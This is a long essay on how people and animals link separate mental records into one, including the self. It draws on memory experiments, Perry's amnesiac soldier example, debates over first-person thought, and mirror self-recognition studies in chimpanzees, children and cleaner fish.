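In the first experiment, participants knew that Bartlett was the lawyer before they read anything else about him, but inferences still took them an extra two-thirds of a second. Anderson thinks many of them created a new node when they read "the lawyer" again. That would be reasonable, because two mentions of a lawyer often refer to different people, which is unusual for two mentions of a name like James Bartlett.

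In the second experiment, he again used a sketch of each person, as he and Hastie had in 1974. Participants practiced recalling the person's name and profession from the sketch, and the extra time that inferences took fell by about half.

The third experiment gave participants a practical reason to think of one person. For each portrait, they learned two adjectives, a nationality and a profession in random order, so they didn't know that later sentences would pair "smart" with "Russian" and "tall" with "lawyer". They could connect the words in each label only by remembering whose portrait they belonged to. This nearly eliminated the slowdown. Mix-ups were least common in this experiment, even though its response times gave the best evidence of a single node.

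Anderson concludes that it is hard to get people to treat two labels as standing for one person, and that giving them a reason to do so helps. Someone can therefore believe and remember an identity statement but still not put later facts about the person in one file.

### Does ordinary reading work this way?

In the experiments this process takes many minutes, but Anderson thinks it happens in a moment whenever we recognize who a description refers to. When you read "The first president of the United States was a bad husband", you first create a node for whoever was the first president. You then realize that this is George Washington and link the new node to the one you already have for him. If you realize this before you take in that he was a bad husband, you attach that fact directly to the old node. Otherwise you copy it there from the new node, so that both nodes have it.

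Readers should then remember the original wording some of the time. In an experiment by Anderson and Gordon Bower, participants who had studied this sentence later had to pick it out from four versions. They chose the right one 65.2% of the time and "George Washington was a bad husband" 21.4% of the time. They rarely chose either sentence that called him a good husband. Andrew Ortony and Richard Anderson found that people remembered the wording better when the description suited the fact, as in "The first man on the moon became a national hero", since the moon landing made Neil Armstrong a hero.

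These results show that people often remember how a sentence referred to someone, even when they know who it was. They are weaker evidence for the steps Anderson describes, because a reader could attach the fact to Washington at once and separately remember some of the words.

### Later research on joined memories

No one seems to have directly replicated these experiments after 1977. Later researchers have mostly studied a related question, how people combine memories of separate events. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, a 2026 review, describes two main explanations. People may join related memories as they learn them, or they may store the memories separately and combine them only when a question requires it. Correct answers alone can't show which explanation is right, so Yu, Schlichting and Duncan, in *Measuring memory integration*, developed a measure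 based on whether people tend to recall related memories together.

Both explanations may be right about the same event. In *Episodic events are flexibly encoded in both integrated and separated neural representations*, Liu, Johansson and Bramão (2026) recorded electrical activity from participants' scalps as they watched short films in which one character met a second, and later films in which the second met a third. Participants were better at connecting the first character with the third when the activity for two related films was more alike, and better at remembering which characters had actually met when it differed more. Those who made the indirect connection also tended to remember who had met whom, so joining the memories did not erase the separate ones.

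As in Anderson's experiments, people were slower to make an indirect connection than to remember a direct one. But nobody in the film study took the first character to be the third. A delay can therefore show that someone is going through an intermediate step without showing that the step identifies one person with another. Anderson's participants treated Bartlett and the lawyer as one man because they accepted that whatever one had done, the other had done. If two people only have a friend in common, you can't conclude from one of them having adopted a child that the other did too.

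Arora, Pletzer and colleagues (2020), in *What's in a Hub?*, scanned the brains of 33 people as they read short stories. Some stories ended with an identity statement, such as "Mr. Dietrich is the dentist", which revealed that a person in the story was someone already mentioned. These endings produced more activity than endings about a new person in several areas toward the back of the brain, including the left inferior parietal lobe. The same areas were more active when participants worked out two sums with the same answer, such as 3 × 8 and 36 – 12. The brain may therefore process explicit identities similarly whether they concern people or numbers, but the scans don't show whether readers linked two records or merged them.

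### Pairing a shape with yourself

Anderson's participants learned about third parties, such as James Bartlett or the lawyer, and not about themselves, so the experiments don't test what happens when a record is joined to a SELF file. If people here too keep whichever record holds more, the SELF file should nearly always survive, and what Perry knew about the holder of a certain library card would gradually move into it.

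Other experiments involve the self but not an identity. Sui, He and Humphreys (2012), in *Perceptual effects of social salience*, asked people to pair simple shapes with themselves and with others, such as a best friend or a stranger. They then saw a shape with a label and judged whether the two belonged together. In a more recent version, *Cognitive and neural underpinnings of friend-prioritization in a perceptual matching task*, participants had one minute to learn three pairings. Each test pair appeared for a tenth of a second, and participants had about a second to answer.

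Across four experiments, Sui and colleagues found that people were faster and more accurate with the shape they had paired with themselves. *Distinct effects of empathy on self–other processing* found the same speed advantage when the shape and label matched, but when they didn't match, it made no difference whose shape it was.

People in these experiments learn to associate the triangle with themselves, but they don't come to believe that they are the triangle. If you learn that the triangle is blue, you don't conclude that you are blue, and if you are hungry, you don't conclude that the triangle is. The advantage doesn't depend on pairing the shape with a person, since *Super-size me* describes a similar one for shapes that people have paired with £9 rather than £1.

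The effect also depends on the task. In *Self-association enhances early attentional selection through automatic prioritization of socially salient signals*, participants showed the usual advantage when they matched shapes with labels. But when they had to decide whose shape it was, their attention selected the shapes they had paired with themselves more slowly. *It's Probably Mine* suggests that when people sort objects into their own and someone else's, part of the advantage comes from how they decide, such as a readiness to answer "mine".

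## Realizing that you are the person named or described

If a name is yours, whatever is true of the person it stands for is true of you. Perry uses a soldier he calls Elwood Fritchey, adapted from a character by the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, to show what you lack if you don't know the name is yours. Elwood performs heroic deeds in a battle, but an injury leaves him with amnesia. He loses his dog tags, wanders far from the fighting and ends up in a military hospital, where nobody can identify him. He gets a list of the soldiers who fought, with a few facts about each, and reads that Elwood Fritchey was born in Broken Bow, Nebraska. He has just learned where he was born, but he doesn't realize that he is Fritchey, so if a nurse asked him for his birthplace, he would say he had no idea.

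In another way he does know who he is. When the nurse brings a tray of food, he says "Good, I am hungry." He can know this without being able to say who he is. He also knows whose mouth the food has to go into, and whose arm will move if he decides to reach for it. He remembers everything since he wandered off, so his SELF file is filling up again. It records that he ate yesterday, that nurses bring him food, and that they will probably continue to do so.

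Elwood therefore has a SELF file and a file on Fritchey, and both are about him. If he accepted "I am Elwood Fritchey," he could apply to himself Fritchey's birthplace, his heroism, and anything else that people have written down or remember under that name.

Perry concludes that people know who they are only relative to some way of picking people out. Elwood can tell which of the two people in his hospital room he is, but not which of the soldiers on the list he is. Similarly, Perry can find himself in the Palo Alto phone book, but he would not be able to find himself on a list of retired Stanford professors that gave only their university ID numbers.

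### The duty roster

Before the battle, Elwood could use his name. Perry imagines him looking at the bulletin board in the barracks each morning to see whether he has kitchen duty. It takes a moment, but it involves several steps:

1. He reads "kitchen duty" next to "Elwood Fritchey". This is also how he would find out about any other soldier's duties.
2. He already accepts that he is Elwood Fritchey, so the information can pass along that link.
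3. His SELF file now contains "has kitchen duty" as well as "is hungry", which he knows from his own stomach. He can conclude that he is hungry and has kitchen duty.
4. He goes to the kitchen.

Perry's description stops at the third step, but the fourth is the reason for having a roster. After the injury, Elwood could read the same line and stop at the first step. He might feel sorry for Fritchey, or look for him to tell him he was late.

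Information can also pass along the link in the other direction. If Elwood wakes up with a fever, he can report that Fritchey is unfit for duty, and a sergeant who has never met him can change the roster.

The link also affects what a person expects to feel. Van Leeuwen describes a Jean Valjean who has forgotten that he is prisoner 24601. Once he remembers, the news that 24601 will go into solitary confinement makes him expect darkness, hunger and a damp stone floor. He may try to hide a bottle of water under his shirt, because he expects that he himself will be thirsty.

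### Making room for facts from outside

Elwood couldn't use the roster if he had only the proto-file SELF*, which can't record that he has kitchen duty because having kitchen duty doesn't feel like anything. A link is useful only if the receiving file can accept information from outside its own channel. Recanati therefore treats linking and the expansion of SELF* into a full SELF file as two aspects of the same development.

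He also has a more general reason for the expansion, based on the philosopher Gareth Evans's Generality Constraint, a condition on having thoughts about a thing at all. If you can think that *a* is F, you must also be able to think that *a* is G, for every property G that you have a conception of. Elwood can think that he is hungry, and he understands what it is to be born in Nebraska. So he must be able to think that he himself was born in Nebraska, even if he has no reason to believe it. SELF* doesn't meet this condition, but the SELF file does.

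Recanati describes SELF* as the nucleus of the larger SELF file, but he admits a difficulty raised by Christopher Peacocke. Suppose you are on a stationary train and the train beside you pulls out. You may feel that you are moving while knowing that you aren't. If SELF* is part of the SELF file, that file will contain "is moving", which you reject. Recanati leaves the problem open. It might be better to think of SELF* as a source whose information normally goes into the SELF file but can be kept out when you have reason to reject it.

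### Two ways of being wrong about yourself

Recanati gives his date of birth as an example of a fact from outside. He learned it from other people, just as he learned his parents'. His thought "I was born in 1952" is therefore identification-dependent, because it rests on two other thoughts: that a certain person he heard about was born in 1952, and that he is that person. If a clerk had given him another child's birth certificate, he could have read the year correctly and still been wrong about when he was born.

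"I am hungry" doesn't divide in this way. Elwood might mistake nerves for hunger, but he can't correctly detect that someone is hungry and then wrongly take that person to be himself, because he normally feels only his own stomach. Philosophers call such judgments immune to error through misidentification. If the duty roster turns out to refer to another Elwood Fritchey, he should stop believing he has kitchen duty, but he has no reason to doubt that he is hungry.

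The same sentence can express either sort of judgment. When Perry's wife tells him that he has lettuce in his teeth, his thought "I have lettuce in my teeth" is identification-dependent, because he has to take himself to be the person she is talking to. But if he feels the lettuce with his tongue, he needs no such identification. The difference lies in his evidence for the thought, not in its content.

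Coliva and Belleri (2013), in *Some observations on François Recanati's Mental Files*, object that even bodily feeling and memory are only contingently about the person who has them. In a case like Perry's crossed nerves, you would need an identity judgment to decide whose hunger you were feeling. They think the SELF file must rest on a relation that cannot fail, and suggest the one between a subject and the thinker of the current thought. Elwood can't be wrong about being the thinker of his current thought, but knowing this won't help him work out which mouth to put the food in. If the aim is to explain how the SELF file guides eating, normally reliable channels seem a better basis than a relation that cannot fail but provides so little information.

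### What could show that you are the one

Elwood can't tell from Fritchey's entry on the list that he is Fritchey, because any other patient could read the same words. Van Leeuwen shows that more detail does not help by itself, using the example of a man at an airport who has forgotten that he is John Perry. The man hears an announcement calling John Perry to the counter at Gate 27A, but stays in his seat. Someone then tells him that John Perry is a philosopher with a white beard who is sitting near that gate. He concludes that the white-bearded philosopher near Gate 27A should go to the counter, but he still doesn't get up.

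Anderson and Perlis state in *The roots of self-awareness* that you can't conclude that you are the person making a mess, however much you know about that person, unless you also believe something of the form "I am F", where F describes that person. Evidence for any link must therefore include something you already take to be true of yourself.

The man at the airport has plenty of evidence of this kind. He feels a beard on his chin, sees in his reflection in the window that it is white, and looks around and finds that he is at Gate 27A. He notices that he is thinking rather deep thoughts about language. The bag next to him contains a book on John Perry's philosophy, with a picture of a white-bearded man. He exclaims, "I am John Perry!" Van Leeuwen explains this by saying that there is too much coincidence between what the man knows about Perry and what he knows about himself.

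How much a match proves depends on how many other people would also match. Suppose that there are three unrelated traits, and that one person in fifty has any given one of them. In an airport with 10,000 people, about 200 will have each trait, but on average fewer than one will have all three. If you have all three, and you know that the announcement is about someone in the building, you have good reason to think it is about you. This assumes that the description is accurate and that the traits are unrelated. Real traits are often related, so more people may match than this calculation suggests. For example, philosophers may be more likely than other people to have white beards.

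You can also find out that you fit a description by ruling out everyone else. Van Leeuwen imagines being on a rowing machine and noticing that someone in the gym doesn't smell too good. He moves to an empty part of the gym and the smell is still there, so he realizes that it is his own. This works only if he has considered all the possibilities, including that the smell comes from a damp towel over his shoulder.

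Elwood's case shows how elimination can go wrong. The missing hero had blue eyes, and so does the patient, but the army's records said that Fritchey's eyes were brown, so the hospital ruled him out. If the staff had compared everything they knew about the patient and Fritchey, they might have suspected a clerical error. Instead, they treated one mismatch as decisive and excluded the right man.

The quickest way for Elwood to find out would be for an old friend to walk in and say "You are Elwood Fritchey." Even then, he may have to make an identity judgment before "you" leads him to his SELF file. Coliva and Belleri describe Recanati's account of how "I" works in conversation. The speaker and the hearer both understand it to mean roughly "the person who utters this 'I'", which leads the speaker to the SELF file and the hearer to a file on the speaker. Coliva and Belleri doubt that people go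 through anything so complicated. But if the account is right, "you" should lead hearers to their SELF files only if they think the speaker is addressing them. People sometimes get this wrong, for example when they wave back at a stranger who was greeting someone behind them. The friend's remark still helps Elwood a lot, because he can see whether the friend is looking at him, but he can't see whether he is Fritchey.

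Perry also mentions a method he takes from Wittgenstein. If Elwood is at dinner with dozens of people and isn't sure which of them he is, he can raise his arm and look around to see whose arm goes up. He knows from the inside that he is raising an arm, and it is unlikely that anyone else will raise one at the same moment. If someone does, he can try again. This tells him which of the people he sees is him, but not which name on the list is his, because raising his arm doesn't single out a name. To find his name, he would need something like a seating plan.

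Each method uses something that Elwood already takes to be about himself, such as the feel of a beard or the raising of an arm. If he needed another identity judgment to connect each of these to himself, he could never start. Anderson and Perlis conclude that the system must be built to put some information into the self-representation automatically, and they work this out for an imaginary robot.

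### When children can use an identity statement

Elwood's friend can expect him to know how to use the statement "You are Elwood Fritchey", but very young children often can't use a statement of this form. Perner, Mauer and Hildenbrand (2011), in *Identity*, tested 41 children between three and five years old with several stories. In one, a zoo keeper named Max needs help finding the right keys. The experimenter took a key from a dish, found that it opened the snake's green cage, put a green marker on one side of it and returned it to the dish. She then took out what seemed to be another key, which opened the lion's yellow cage, and put a yellow marker on it. Then she pretended to discover the green marker on the back. She let the child inspect the key and said that the yellow key was the same as the green key.

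With the green side facing up, she asked whether this key would open the lion's cage, the food store and the snake's cage. Children passed if they correctly answered yes, no and yes. In a control condition, she didn't return the key to the dish between the two cages, so the children could see all along that one key opened both. Many more children passed this version, so the difficulty was not in understanding that one key can open two locks.

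The same children took a false-belief test in which Laura puts a book in a green box and leaves, and her brother moves it to a yellow box. To pass, children had to say that Laura would look in the green box and then give a sensible explanation of why she went there. Children who passed the identity test tended to pass this one too, with a correlation of 0.57, or 0.39 after adjusting for age.

This might have been because the key test also involves a false belief, since the children first think there are two keys. Perner and colleagues therefore gave 78 children a different test, in which a boy called Peter finds a bag and has to return it. In most versions, the child first sees a man in ordinary clothes go into a fire station, and the experimenter calls him "the firefighter". A dog outside then tells Peter something about the bag's owner. Two men come to the door, and the child has to point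 to the owner.

| Version | What the child learns about the owner | The men at the door | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory control | The bag belongs to the firefighter | Both in ordinary clothes | Over 88% correct |
| Attribution control | The bag is Mr. Müller's, and he is *a* firefighter | One dressed as a firefighter | Over 88% correct |
| Identity | The bag is Mr. Müller's, and he is *the* firefighter | Both in ordinary clothes | 50% passed both stories |

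In the attribution control, the child can identify Mr. Müller from his uniform, so the story does not begin with a man going into the station. In the identity version, the child knows Mr. Müller only by name and has to connect him with a particular man seen earlier. Performance on the identity version had a correlation of 0.68 with performance on false-belief tests, and still 0.50 after adjustment for age and verbal intelligence. Perner and colleagues think both tests require children to separate a thing from the way someone thinks of it.

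Horowitz (2015), in *Mistaken Identity*, repeated the story test with 45 children and found no reliable correlation with false belief. Horowitz suspects that the story misleads children, who tend to assume that a new label belongs to a new person. In an easier version, the man was called "Mr. Smith" when he went into the building, the dog said that Mr. Smith was the firefighter, and Peter learned only after that that the bag was the firefighter's. About nine in ten of the older children, who were four or five, passed this version. For the standard version, one comparison in the thesis implies that half of the older children passed, but another implies about 70%.

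According to Horowitz, the easier version shows that the standard one makes demands that have little to do with understanding identity. But the change in order may make the task easier by removing the need to link files. Like Anderson's adults who learned an identity first, children who already know that Mr. Smith is the firefighter can put the new fact straight into one file, whereas in the standard version they have to link two. The missing correlation is a more serious problem for Perner and colleagues, though a moderate correlation would be easy to miss with 45 children.

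What passing a false-belief test shows is also less clear than it once was. *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025) describes a puzzling finding that children who have begun to pass these tests start to fail similar ones in which the character's belief is true. Some researchers conclude that four-year-olds don't yet reason about beliefs and instead use a rule such as "people who haven't seen what happened will get it wrong". Others think that the true-belief questions simply confuse them. The evidence that three-year-olds struggle with identity statements holds either way, but the claim that identity and false-belief tests measure one new ability depends on which view is right.

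Children take longer still to work out how someone who hasn't made the link will behave. Huemer, Perner and Leahy (2017), in *Mental files theory of mind*, tested 129 children aged from about three to seven with objects such as a die that is also an eraser. The children knew about both uses, but a puppet called Heinz didn't. Most children correctly said that Heinz didn't know the die was an eraser, but when he wanted an eraser, many who passed only the simpler false-belief questions had trouble predicting where he would look. They seemed to expect he might look in the box with the die.

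The difficulty arose only if Heinz saw the die after the children had learned that it was an eraser. If he saw it before that, or only heard where it was, these children were right at least 73% of the time. Huemer and colleagues suggest that children keep files on what Heinz has in mind in addition to their own files. When he looks at an object for which they already have two files, they wrongly attribute both to him.

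No child in these experiments had to discover that "the firefighter" referred to them. The experiments therefore tested the general ability to join two files, and joining a file to the SELF file may be easier or harder.

### Is there a special first-person kind of thought?

Cases like Elwood's have persuaded many philosophers that the thoughts people express with "I" are of a special kind, called *de se* thoughts. Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, deny that anyone needs such thoughts to act. Their example is François, who ducks under a table just before someone shoots at him. The usual explanation is that he believes "I am in danger" and wants to be safe. In Cappelen and Dever's explanation, he believes that François is in danger, wants François to be safe, and believes that François will be safe if François ducks. They think this explanation can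 be complete without the belief "I am François".

The obvious reply is that François might have amnesia. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency*, José Luis Bermúdez argues that François could have all these beliefs and desires and still not duck if he thought he was someone else. Magidor, another skeptic, points out that many things, including purely physical constraints, can stop people from acting on their beliefs and desires. Someone who is paralyzed won't duck either, but nobody thinks an explanation of why François ducked has to mention that he wasn't paralyzed.

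A better reply compares François with a bystander, Anais, who has the same beliefs about him and also wants him to be safe. François ducks, but Anais runs for help. Cappelen and Dever originally answered that each person has an inventory of possible actions and acts when an intention matches one of them. "François ducks" is in François's inventory but not in Anais's. But as Ninan, in *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, and others have argued, we also need to explain why only François ducks when both of them could. The natural explanation is that François believes he is François and Anais doesn't believe that she is.

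Cappelen and Dever now say that they meant the inventory only as a proof of concept. They add other possibilities, such as a helpful god who notices that François believes François is in danger and sends him under the table. A less helpful god would wait until François also believed "I am François". They construct such cases by removing the first-person belief and having something else cause the action. This shows that the cause needn't be a first-person belief. But something still has to connect what François thinks about François with the movements of the right body, and in this example the god does.

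Ruth Millikan defends another version of skepticism. She proposes that each of us has an "active self-name", a mental name for the person we know how to move directly. She denies that it works like the word "I", whose reference depends on who is speaking. If François's mental name for François has this role and he also files what he feels under it, then by Perry's test it labels his SELF file. If François had amnesia, he would have lost the connection between this file and the one that holds what he reads about "François" in the newspaper.

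Magidor's main target is a different claim, the "myth" that *de se* thoughts force philosophers to change their theories of what people believe. Ninan explains the skeptics' case with David Lewis's example of a madman, Heimson, who believes that he is David Hume. Lewis thought this was a problem for the theory that the content of a belief is a set of possible worlds, since there are no worlds in which Heimson is Hume. But Heimson's loyal wife might also believe that Heimson is Hume, and her belief raises the same problem without being about herself.

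Ninan agrees that many of the usual arguments fail in this way, but thinks one problem remains. Philosophers expect the content of a belief to help explain what people do and to explain when they agree. But as in Perry's supermarket, agreeing and acting alike don't always go together. If Elwood thinks "I am hungry" and the nurse thinks "he is hungry", they agree, but only Elwood lifts the food to his own mouth. Two patients who each think "I am hungry" will both eat, but they don't agree about anyone's hunger. So no single content can explain both the agreement and the action.

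Perry's position is closer to the skeptics' than his reputation suggests. In 2023 he denied that there are any "mental indexicals", counterparts in thought of words like "I" and "here". His point was about explanations. If a doctor asks Perry why he has come, "John Perry is having a lot of headaches" is not a helpful answer, although it reports the same fact as "I am having a lot of headaches". He thinks the difference between what people believe and how they believe it usually has nothing to do with indexicals. A newborn that sees a nipple in front of it will suck without using any counterpart of "I".

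*Defending Moderate De Se Skepticism* describes a position that fits this well. On this position, intentional action requires a special kind of mental state about the thinker, but that state does not refer the way "I" does. This is a bigger problem for Recanati, because he models how files refer on how indexicals refer. If the moderate skeptics are right, he needs another account of why Elwood's SELF file stands for Elwood. Elwood would still have to link that file to his file on Fritchey before the roster could lead him to go to the kitchen.

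## Recognizing yourself in a mirror

Elwood came across himself as a name on a list. In front of a mirror, people come across themselves as a figure they can see, so the file that has to join the SELF file is a perceptual buffer. Mach went through this on the bus. For someone who has a smudge on their cheek and doesn't know it, the steps are these:

1. They see a figure in a frame on the wall, and a buffer opens for it. The buffer records a face with a smudge.
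2. They get evidence that the figure is themselves. They lift a hand, feel it rise, and see the figure's hand rise at the same moment. Or they know the face from earlier mirrors and photographs.
3. They link the buffer to the SELF file.
4. The smudge passes along the link, so the SELF file now contains "has a smudge on the cheek".
5. They reach for their own cheek and not for the glass.

Now suppose the frame is empty. Your identical twin is standing behind it, dressed like you and copying your movements, and the twin has the smudge. You go through all five steps and wipe a clean cheek, because your judgment was identification-dependent. Once you notice the trick, you give up "I have a smudge" and keep "that person has a smudge".

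In the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, Harpo dresses as Groucho and mimics him, pretending to be his reflection. *Mirrors, Misidentification, and the Sense of the Self* uses this scene to argue that practiced adults use mirrors by skill, without making an identity judgment, much as an angler who feels a tug on the line can find the fish without first forming a description of it. Suppose Harpo has a hair out of place and Groucho concludes that he himself does. On this view, Groucho doesn't even know that *someone* has a hair out of place, because his only reason for thinking so is his false belief about himself.

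The point about skill seems right, since people don't stop to work out who is in a bathroom mirror. The claim about knowledge is harder to accept. Groucho is looking straight at the untidy hair. If someone told him about the trick, he would stop believing that his own hair was untidy but still believe that the hair of the man in front of him was. People revise their beliefs in this way when they drop a link, so even a practiced mirror user seems to rely on a link that is already in place, just as Elwood didn't decide again each day that he was Fritchey.

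### The mark test

To test whether an animal that sees its reflection will touch its own face, psychologists mark the face in a spot the animal can see only in a mirror. Gordon Gallup first did this with chimpanzees in 1970. In *Self-Recognition in Primates*, he describes keeping young wild-born chimpanzees in separate cages, each with a full-length mirror, for ten days. At first they bobbed, called and made threats, as they would at a strange chimpanzee. After two or three days they began using the mirror to pick food from between their teeth, groom places they couldn't otherwise see, and make faces.

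Gallup thought the chimpanzees had recognized themselves but doubted that his impressions would convince anyone else, so he anesthetized each one and painted red dye on one eyebrow ridge and the top of the opposite ear. He had tried the dye on his own skin to make sure he couldn't feel or smell it. When the animals had recovered, he counted how often they touched the marks, first without the mirror and then with it. They touched them more than 25 times as often with the mirror. Some also looked at their fingers afterwards and sniffed them.

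A chimpanzee might touch its own brow without linking any mental files. Boyle mentions the possibility, in *Mirror Self Recognition and Self-Identification*, that an animal thinks something like "that guy's marked – maybe I am too?" Gallup's control group counts against this. He also marked chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. When they saw their reflections, they behaved as if they had met another chimpanzee, one with red marks on its face, and none touched their own marks.

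The psychologist Cecilia Heyes raised another objection: Gallup always tested without the mirror first, so the chimpanzees may have been drowsy from the anesthetic then and more active later, touching their faces more often by chance. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito reply in *The Mirror Test* that most researchers wait for a full recovery, and that some have marked chimpanzees without anesthetic and got the same result. In a later experiment, chimpanzees with a mirror touched the marked brow and ear far more than the unmarked brow and ear. Their interest was also greatest just after the mirror appeared and then faded, whereas an animal slowly waking up should touch its face more and more.

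Monkeys did much worse. Gallup tested three species of macaque for up to 21 days and saw no sign of self-recognition. He later gave one macaque more than 2,400 hours with a mirror over five months, but it also showed no sign of self-recognition. Yet monkeys can use mirrors for other purposes. They turn around to find food they have seen in a mirror, and Japanese macaques have learned to guide an arm to a target when they can see the arm only in the mirror. So they can link a reflection to food behind them, but apparently not to themselves.

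Researchers have since reported that dolphins, Asian elephants and magpies pass the test, though the evidence often comes from very few animals. For example, in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales*, Reiss (2026) exposed four belugas to a mirror. Two behaved in ways that seemed directed at themselves, and one of those two passed one of the first mark tests.

Robert Epstein and colleagues trained pigeons to peck at marks on their own bodies with the help of a mirror. Gallup and his co-authors compare this to teaching people the answers to an IQ test, and add that the pigeons did not go on to preen in front of the mirror, as they should have if they had recognized themselves. This is a good reason to look at what else an animal does with a mirror. Unlike a response trained to one kind of spot, a link should carry over anything the animal can see on the figure. Gallup's chimpanzees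 had already found several uses for the mirror before he marked them.

### When children pass

Researchers can mark children without an anesthetic. In *A longitudinal study of the emerging self*, Kristen-Antonow, Sodian and colleagues (2015) followed 89 German children from nine months to four years of age and gave them the mark test at 24 months. Each child first looked in a large mirror at least three times. Away from the mirror, a parent then wiped the child's nose or cheek with a cloth that had lipstick on it. The experimenter then drew the child's attention back to the reflection. Of the 69 children with usable results, 68% touched the mark, including 85% of the girls and 51% of the boys.

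Some children pass the mirror test from about 18 months, but the age varies with their upbringing. Kristen-Antonow and colleagues cite a comparison in which children passed earlier in Greece, where parents spent more time face to face with them, than in Cameroon, where parents relied more on body contact. Costa Rican children came in between. A child who fails at age two may therefore lack a certain kind of experience with faces rather than the ability to link files.

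The same study tested whether babies' earlier behaviour predicted passing the mark test. At nine months, an experimenter played with each baby and then suddenly kept a blank face. Babies who looked at her less during the blank face were more likely to pass the mark test 15 months later. At twelve months, each baby sat opposite two adults, one of whom copied whatever the baby did with a toy while the other did something else at the same moments. Babies who paid more attention to the adult copying them were no more likely to pass the mark test (the correlation was only 0.09). This is a little surprising if children pass by noticing that a figure moves as they do, but the copying adult was clearly someone else, so noticing the match gave the babies no reason to think "that's me".

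### Matching movements or having a concept of yourself

Researchers still disagree about what an animal needs in order to pass the mirror test. The psychologist Robert Mitchell proposes that it needs only two abilities. It must understand that mirrors give accurate images of things, and it must be able to turn the feeling of its own movements into a rough visual outline of its body. On his account, the animal can then compare this outline with the figure in the mirror, notice that they change together, and infer that the figure is an image of its own body, without having any thoughts about its mind.

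Gallup and his colleagues interpret mirror recognition much more richly. They argue that an animal couldn't recognize itself in a mirror without already having a sense of self. They also argue that an animal with a sense of self can use its own experience to work out what others feel and want, so they expect species that fail the mark test not to sympathize with others or deliberately deceive them.

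Boyle thinks the rich reading assumes more than the task requires and the lean one leaves something out. An animal only has to work out that it has a mark on its face, which doesn't require thinking about its own mind. But if matching were enough, it would be hard to explain why monkeys fail. They understand mirrors well enough to find food with them, and they know roughly what they look like because they can see much of their own bodies. Even an animal that noticed a perfect match in movement might take the reflection for an image it controls, like a cursor on a screen.

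According to Boyle, the missing part is the thought "that's me". She compares it to Winnie-the-Pooh's realization that the "woozle" tracks he has been following around a thicket are his own. Like Perry with his trail of sugar, Pooh must identify himself with something he had thought of only from the outside. When a monkey identifies a reflected banana with the real banana, both representations come from sight. To identify itself with a reflection, the monkey has to match something it sees with whatever representation it uses to register hunger or the position of its limbs, and that representation doesn't describe what sort of thing the monkey is.

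The three positions agree about more of the operation than the dispute suggests:

| | Mitchell | Boyle | Gallup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer for the figure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main evidence that the figure is oneself | Seen movements match felt ones | A match in movement or looks | The reflection does whatever the animal does |
| The judgment "that's me" | Follows from the match and an understanding of mirrors | A separate and difficult step | An inference that requires a sense of self |
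| What the animal must already be able to represent about itself | The outline of its body | Itself as one object among others | Itself as a lasting agent with a mind |

Recanati's proto-file SELF\* suggests one way to describe what Boyle thinks monkeys lack. If they have only this proto-file and no full SELF file, linking it to the reflection would have no effect, because the proto-file could not take in information about a mark seen on a reflected face. The weakness of this explanation, and of Boyle's, is that the main evidence that monkeys can't think "that's me" is that they fail the mark test. Another task that requires the same thought but no mirror, such as a version of Pooh's tracks, would help.

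There is evidence that looks matter as well as movement. Kristen-Antonow and colleagues describe an experiment in which two-year-olds wore unfamiliar trousers and had to find a mark on their legs. Those who had seen the trousers for just 30 seconds found the mark readily, but those who hadn't did worse, even though their legs also moved in time with the reflection. The children seem to have compared the reflection with an up-to-date idea of how they looked. But those who hadn't seen the trousers may have recognized the legs as their own and still had no reason to find a sticker there surprising, because they didn't know what was on their legs.

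*The self-reference memory bias is preceded by an other-reference bias in infancy* (Grosse Wiesmann, Rothmaler and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that fits a richer reading. The researchers showed 73 children aged 18 months a series of unfamiliar objects and put each into one of two boxes, telling the children that one box was theirs and the other belonged to a puppet called Sven. Later the children saw each object on a screen next to a slightly altered version. If they consistently looked longer at the original, the researchers took this as a sign that they remembered it.

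Children who passed the mark test tended to remember their own objects better than Sven's. Those who failed were about the same age but remembered only Sven's. So the change that lets a child pass also seems to affect how they use other information about themselves, which a skill in matching movements would not obviously do. The evidence is modest, because the advantage for their own objects was weak among the children who passed and became clear only in a second experiment with children between 20 and 40 months old.

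### Fish that recognize a photograph

Evidence also comes from the cleaner fish, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish. Because it has no hands, it scrapes its body against rocks to remove things. Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023), in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, put a brown mark resembling a parasite on the throats of ten fish that were used to mirrors. None of them scraped their throats while the mirror was covered, but all ten did once they could see the mirror.

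The researchers then asked whether the fish needed to see movement. They showed them still photographs and counted attacks over five minutes:

| Photograph | Before the fish had seen a mirror | After they had passed the mark test |
|---|---|---|
| Own face and body | 24.5 | 1.4 |
| Stranger's face and body | 26.6 | 20.2 |
| Own face on a stranger's body | Not tested | 2.1 |
| Stranger's face on own body | Not tested | 19.0 |

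A photograph doesn't move, so after their time with the mirror the fish must have recognized the face. But they might just have grown used to it, as they do with neighbors. Kohda and colleagues tested this using cleaner fish's tendency to become more aggressive toward a neighbor that leaves its territory and then returns. In this situation, the fish attacked a photograph of a neighbor about nine times in five minutes, but a photograph of their own face only 1.5 times. However, they had probably seen their own face more than the neighbor's, so familiarity might still explain the difference.

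The last experiment provides stronger evidence. Eight fish that had never had a mark each saw a photograph of itself with a mark on its throat. Six of them scraped their own throats. None did so when they saw a photograph of themselves without a mark or of a fish they knew with one. The six fish had apparently applied information from the photograph to their own bodies, and it was false of them, as in the case of the twin behind the empty frame. But the numbers are small. One fish made 14 of the 22 scrapes, and three of the six scraped only once.

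Kohda and colleagues suggest that the fish first use movement to find out that the reflection is theirs, and then remember the face. Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, examined the order of events by marking nine fish before they had ever seen a mirror. Seven first attacked the reflection, for between half a minute and half an hour. After a pause, all nine approached it, lined up with it and watched it as they swam away, as if to check whether it moved with them. Six scraped their throats within two hours of first seeing the mirror, each only after finishing these checks.

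This is the order in which a link should form: first a buffer for a stranger, then evidence, then a transfer. Sogawa and colleagues go further and argue that the fish learn too quickly for this to be an association, so the fish must have been self-aware before they saw the mirror. But animals can learn some associations from a single experience, so fast learning is weak evidence against one here. In half an hour, a fish might learn to connect the face in the mirror with its own body, and to scrape its body when it sees a spot on that face. It would be better to test whether the fish use the reflection to learn other things about themselves, and whether they stop doing so if it no longer moves as they do.

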